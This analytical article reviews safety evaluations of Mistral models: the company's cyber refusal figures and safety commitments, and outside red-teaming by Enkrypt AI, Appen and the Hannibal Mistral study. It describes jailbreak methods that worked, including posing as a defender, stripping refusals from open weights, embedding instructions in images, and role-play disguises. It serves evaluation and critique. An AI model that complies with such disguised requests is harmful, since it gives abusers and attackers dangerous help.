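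Mistral also argues that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models and that defenders need tools to match. If jailbreaks are that easy, refusals mostly burden honest users. But a closed provider can at least look for jailbreaks in its traffic and ban the people responsible, though imperfectly. The argument also implies that Large 4's own refusals, which Mistral offers as evidence of safety, have less value.

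### The 96.6% refusal rate

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, and that its built-in guardrails can tell defensive work from offensive work. The requests are the cyber-related prompts from three public benchmarks. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests that researchers use to measure how well jailbreaks work. AgentHarm tests whether a model equipped with software tools will carry out harmful tasks of several steps. Mistral compared its model with four other open models:

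| Model (developer) | Malicious cyber requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, released version | 97 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 94 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 51 |

The gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek's model is too wide to be chance. The three-point lead over Kimi K3 is less certain, because the cyber portion of these benchmarks may be small. Only ten of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, for instance, concern malware and hacking. Mistral also ran the comparison itself. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company neglects refusals, at least in cybersecurity. Large 4 became slightly more likely to refuse in the same three weeks that its coding improved.

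The figure is much less informative about a careful attacker. Benchmark requests of this kind usually make their harmful purpose plain, but the vulnerability test does not, and Large 4 completes about four-fifths of it. An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in open-source software can ask the model to reproduce the flaw so that it can be patched, as a defender would. A model that sees only the text of the request often can't tell the two apart, so Mistral can't train it to be fully useful to defenders without also helping attackers who imitate them.

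The 96.6% also applies only to the model as Mistral released it, because a user who changes the weights can change the behavior it measures. If someone removes the refusals, the rate could be close to zero while the model keeps most of its skill. Changes made without harmful intent can also affect the rate, so a company that retrains Large 4 on its own code, or uses a compressed copy, should repeat the test before relying on Mistral's number. The rate is useful to a deployer who wants a well-behaved product, but it sets no upper limit on what a hostile user could do with the published weights.

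### What Mistral has promised

Mistral and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. They also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining this before the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind in March 2025, and Mistral was not among them.

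A threshold of this sort matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because a company can withdraw a hosted model if it later finds that the model exceeds the threshold. The company has to make that judgement before it releases open weights, and it should assume that some users will remove the model's refusals.

In 2025 Mistral also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable ones. A company must adopt a safety framework for these models and send a report on each one to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish summaries only where they are necessary for dealing with the risks, so outsiders may never see the full documents. Mistral offers documentation for Large 3 on its governance page, where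 it classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk.

Large 4 probably belongs in the stricter category. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, for roughly two months by Franzen's account. If each chip averaged 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate for this hardware, they would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in those two months (5.2 million seconds). At half that rate, the total would be almost exactly at the threshold.

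Mistral's most detailed promises concern child sexual abuse. In *Child abuse prevention*, the company adopts principles developed with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual exploitation, and All Tech Is Human. It commits to removing abuse material from its training data, stress-testing its models for their ability to produce such material, adding a child-safety section to its model documentation, and publishing reports on its progress. The text seems to be a shared template that Mistral barely edited, since it still contains an unfilled placeholder for a link to Thorn's material.

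Some of these measures would protect people even after a model is downloaded, because cleaner training data and better refusals affect the weights. Others depend on a server that Mistral runs. Mistral promises to detect abusive material in inputs and outputs, let users report it and enforce its rules, but it can do none of this for a private copy. Protection for open models therefore depends mostly on the stress tests before release. Enkrypt AI, a security company, tested Mistral's Pixtral models for this kind of harm in 2025.

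## What outside tests of Mistral's models found

Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large (version 25.02), which accept text and images and answer in text. Enkrypt AI used Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform and Pixtral Large through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that offers models from many developers. Enkrypt AI wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then turned each into a combination of text and image.

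Enkrypt AI measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that a study counts as producing harmful output. The rate was 68% on average and 90% for prompts about weapons. These figures imply a rate of about 59% for prompts about child exploitation if all 700 prompts counted equally, or 46% if Enkrypt AI averaged the rates for the two subjects.

Human reviewers helped with the grading. On child exploitation, they looked for implicit compliance, suggestive language or a failure to break off the exchange. This strict standard suits the subject, but some of the "successes" it counted would have been of little practical use to an abuser. Enkrypt AI published one example from this part of the test, with the harmful passages blacked out. Both models complied and included a note, which an abuser could ignore, that the information was for education and prevention.

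### Where "60 times" comes from

In the findings that drew most attention, Enkrypt AI reported that the Pixtral models were 60 times as prone as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text on child sexual exploitation. It also reported that they were 18 to 40 times as prone to produce dangerous information about weapons.

When the safer model's rate of harmful answers is close to zero, a few answers can greatly change the ratio between two models' rates. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 300 of 500 prompts and model B to five, so A's rate is 60 times B's. If B had given one harmful answer, the ratio would be 300. If reviewers decided that B had given ten instead of five, the ratio would fall to 30, even though A's rate would be unchanged and the gap between the models would narrow only from 59 percentage points to 58.

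Enkrypt AI's numbers seem to be of this kind. If Pixtral's rate was between 46% and 59%, a ratio of 60 implies a rate of 1% or less for the comparison models, which is four or five prompts out of 500. The weapons ratio is 40 in the report's summary but 18 in its main text. With Pixtral at 90%, those ratios imply comparison rates of about 2% and 5%, so five or six answers out of 200 could account for the discrepancy. The report has other inconsistencies. It applies the ratio of 60 sometimes to both Pixtral models and sometimes to Pixtral Large alone, and one passage lists cybersecurity among the weapons topics instead of radiological and nuclear material.

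The ratios therefore deserve little weight, but a model that gives unsafe answers to around half of a set of prompts about abusing children has a serious problem, however well other models do.

Enkrypt AI had a commercial interest in such a result. It sells red-teaming and guardrails, including through AWS Marketplace, and its report recommends that companies adopt both. It also kept nearly all of its prompts private, which was responsible given the subject but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

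### How Mistral, Thorn and AWS responded

Mistral did not dispute the findings in its reply to Euronews. Davies's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and reports that it would examine the results in detail. The spokesperson also called red-teaming for abuse material essential and said Mistral was "partnering with Thorn on the topic." But Thorn, the nonprofit whose child-safety principles Mistral had adopted the year before, told Euronews that it was not then working with Mistral on any red-teaming, though the two were in discussions.

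Mistral had promised to stress-test its models for this harm, so it may have been testing them without Thorn's help. If so, the tests either missed attacks like Enkrypt AI's or did not lead to effective fixes.

ITEdgeNews' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack*, which reads like a pitch to journalists, paraphrases AWS as emphasising collaboration on safety measures.

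### Appen's tests in English and Spanish

Researchers at Appen, a company that prepares and labels data for AI developers, have run larger and better documented tests. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios involving illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. Attacks on Pixtral 12B succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 39% for Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, 19% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

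*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from the same four developers on the same scenarios between October 2025 and January 2026. Translators also put the prompts into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated every answer in that language for harm on a five-point scale, which produced 52,272 ratings.

| Attack success rate (%) | English, with image | English, text only | Spanish, with image | Spanish, text only | Overall |
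|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 45.5 | 55.4 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.9 | 30.5 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 11.3 |

Pixtral Large averaged 50.5% in English, about 12 points lower than the 62.4% Pixtral 12B scored earlier. Ford and colleagues instead compare Pixtral 12B's English-only figure with Pixtral Large's overall 41.2%, a gap of about 21 points that overstates the improvement.

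Even the 12 points are uncertain, because the result depends on who rates the answers. An earlier paper, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), reported English results for what appear to be the same answers, but with 12 raters instead of nine. Its rates were 55% for Pixtral Large, 27% for GPT-5 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 50.5%, 18.1% and 11.3% with nine raters. To produce that difference for Claude, the three raters left out of the later paper must have found harm in roughly 40% of its answers, against 11% for the other nine.

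The team had a legitimate reason for dropping three of the 12 raters, which was to balance the English and Spanish panels, but doing so changed one of its conclusions. With all 12 included, the OpenAI and Anthropic models had become more vulnerable than their predecessors, but with nine, their vulnerability had barely changed. Pixtral Large came last of the four models in English either way, so its rank is much more certain than its exact score.

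In Spanish, Qwen Omni did worse than Pixtral Large, averaging 35.6% against 32.0%, the reverse of their English ranking. The same nine people rated both models, so a generally lenient panel can't explain the reversal. Leniency might explain part of Pixtral Large's fall from 50.5% in English, and the translated prompts may also have been less persuasive. The researchers suggest instead that safety training is tuned to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks and misses it in Spanish. That would more naturally make Spanish attacks succeed more often, but Pixtral Large and GPT-5 both resisted them better than English ones. Whatever the cause, the English ranking is an unreliable guide for a Mexican company choosing between Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni.

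### What counts as a successful attack

Ford and colleagues counted any answer rated above "not at all harmful" as a success. The 55.4% figure for Pixtral Large on English text prompts can therefore include "mildly harmful" answers, defined as having only a minor or negligible impact, so it doesn't show that more than half of the answers were dangerous.

Other studies define a successful attack differently. *Evaluating Mistral 7B Instruct Jailbreak Vulnerabilities* reports an average attack success rate of 74.2% for an older text model on 3,200 prompts, and its method relies on classifiers that detect refusals. Suppose a model given ten adversarial prompts refuses four, gives harmless answers to three, mildly harmful answers to two and detailed, dangerous instructions to one. Its attack success rate is 60% if everything except a refusal counts, 30% by Appen's rule, and 10% if only serious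 harm counts. The 74.2% for Mistral 7B and the 50.5% for Pixtral Large therefore do not show that Pixtral Large is safer.

The models' overall ranking was the same when the researchers analysed all five levels of harm, so Appen's low threshold for harm doesn't explain why Pixtral Large did poorly against the others. Appen counted outright refusals as harmless, and Van Doren and Ford note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused often. Neither Appen nor Enkrypt AI reports how often the models refused harmless requests, so a deployer can't tell from these rates which model best balances avoiding harm with answering harmless requests.

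### Were images to blame?

Enkrypt AI and Appen both found the Pixtral models more vulnerable than the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested, but they differ greatly on the size of the gap. In Appen's English tests, Pixtral Large's attack success rate was about three times GPT-5's and four and a half times Claude's, far below the 60 times Enkrypt AI reported. Appen tested a broader range of harms and set a lower bar for counting an attack as successful, so no model's rate was close to zero and its ratios are less volatile.

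They also suggest different levels of danger from images. When Enkrypt AI (2025) announced its results, it blamed instructions buried in image files rather than malicious text. But it described no test of the same requests in plain text, so it can't show that the images made the difference. Appen ran both versions, and in English Pixtral Large failed about ten points more often on text alone.

Enkrypt AI could still be right about its own attacks. Only 89 of Appen's 363 image prompts put the harmful text inside the image, while most paired harmful text with a harmless picture. The two companies also tested different harms. But a deployer who read Enkrypt AI's announcement and screened only images would have left Pixtral Large exposed to the attacks that worked best in Appen's English tests.

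### A bare model or a guarded product

Neither company mentions using safe_prompt or Mistral's moderation service, and Enkrypt AI does not mention using AWS's guardrails either. Mistral's safeguards are opt-in, so both companies most likely tested the models without them. The results are evidence about the models' built-in refusals but reveal little about how well a carefully guarded product would do.

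Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what moderation, if any, each developer applied behind its API. If OpenAI or Anthropic filtered requests by default, the study compared an unfiltered Mistral model with filtered competitors. That comparison would still be fair for customers who plan to use each API with its default settings, but it would exaggerate the differences in training.

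Someone who downloads the weights needs to know how often the model gives harmful answers without a filter, and that rate applies only if nobody has weakened the model's refusals. A bank that filters its chatbot needs the rate for the whole system. If a model gives harmful answers to 50% of attacks and a filter catches 80% of those answers, harmful answers reach users in 10% of attacks. The bank would have to measure the filter's catch rate on the same attacks, because a disguise that gets past the model's refusals may get past the filter too.

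When Enkrypt AI published its report, a deployer could have used Mistral's Moderation API to check the Pixtral models' answers, which were text. The API could not have read instructions inside an image, and Shieldstral, which can judge images, came out 15 months later. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that developers report safety results from both before and after they add safeguards, because either set alone can hide important risks.

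NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Mistral's own chatbot, Le Chat, and found that it repeated false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state propaganda in more than half of cases, according to OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026). Stronger refusals of criminal requests would not fix this, and neither would Mistral's moderation service, because none of its 11 categories covers false political claims.

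### Tests of the 2026 models

The Pixtral results cover older models, and there is little outside evidence on their successors. *Hannibal Mistral*, the small study in which two models from spring 2026 refused at least 93% of plainly harmful requests, also tested role-play. It repeated the 30 requests while asking the models to answer as a fictional or historical character. An automated grader scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1.

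Without role-play, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 0.03 to 0.04, about the same as open models from other developers. With role-play, every Mistral model in the study scored between 0.45 and 0.51, while the other developers' models stayed at about 0.04 on average. The wording was not tuned to make the attack work, and even heroic characters raised the scores. Role-play was also one of the more effective strategies in Appen's tests.

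Thirty requests are too few for precise rates, but a jump from 0.04 to nearly 0.5 is too large to attribute to chance. The results show that a model can have a high refusal rate on blunt requests and still have almost no resistance to a simple disguise. The comparison covered only five fairly small open models, so it does not show how Mistral Medium 3.5 compares with the leading closed ones. Role-play reportedly worked on Le Chat too, though it sometimes took another attempt or two, and the chatbot's slower "thinking" mode reportedly resisted somewhat better. Usage limits prevented a thorough test.

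No independent safety test of Mistral Large 4 appears to have come out in the five weeks since Mistral released its weights. Mistral's own 96.6% refusal rate covers only cyber requests. It is still unknown whether role-play defeats Large 4 as easily as it defeated the earlier models, but testing this would take little work because the code and prompts for *Hannibal Mistral* are published.
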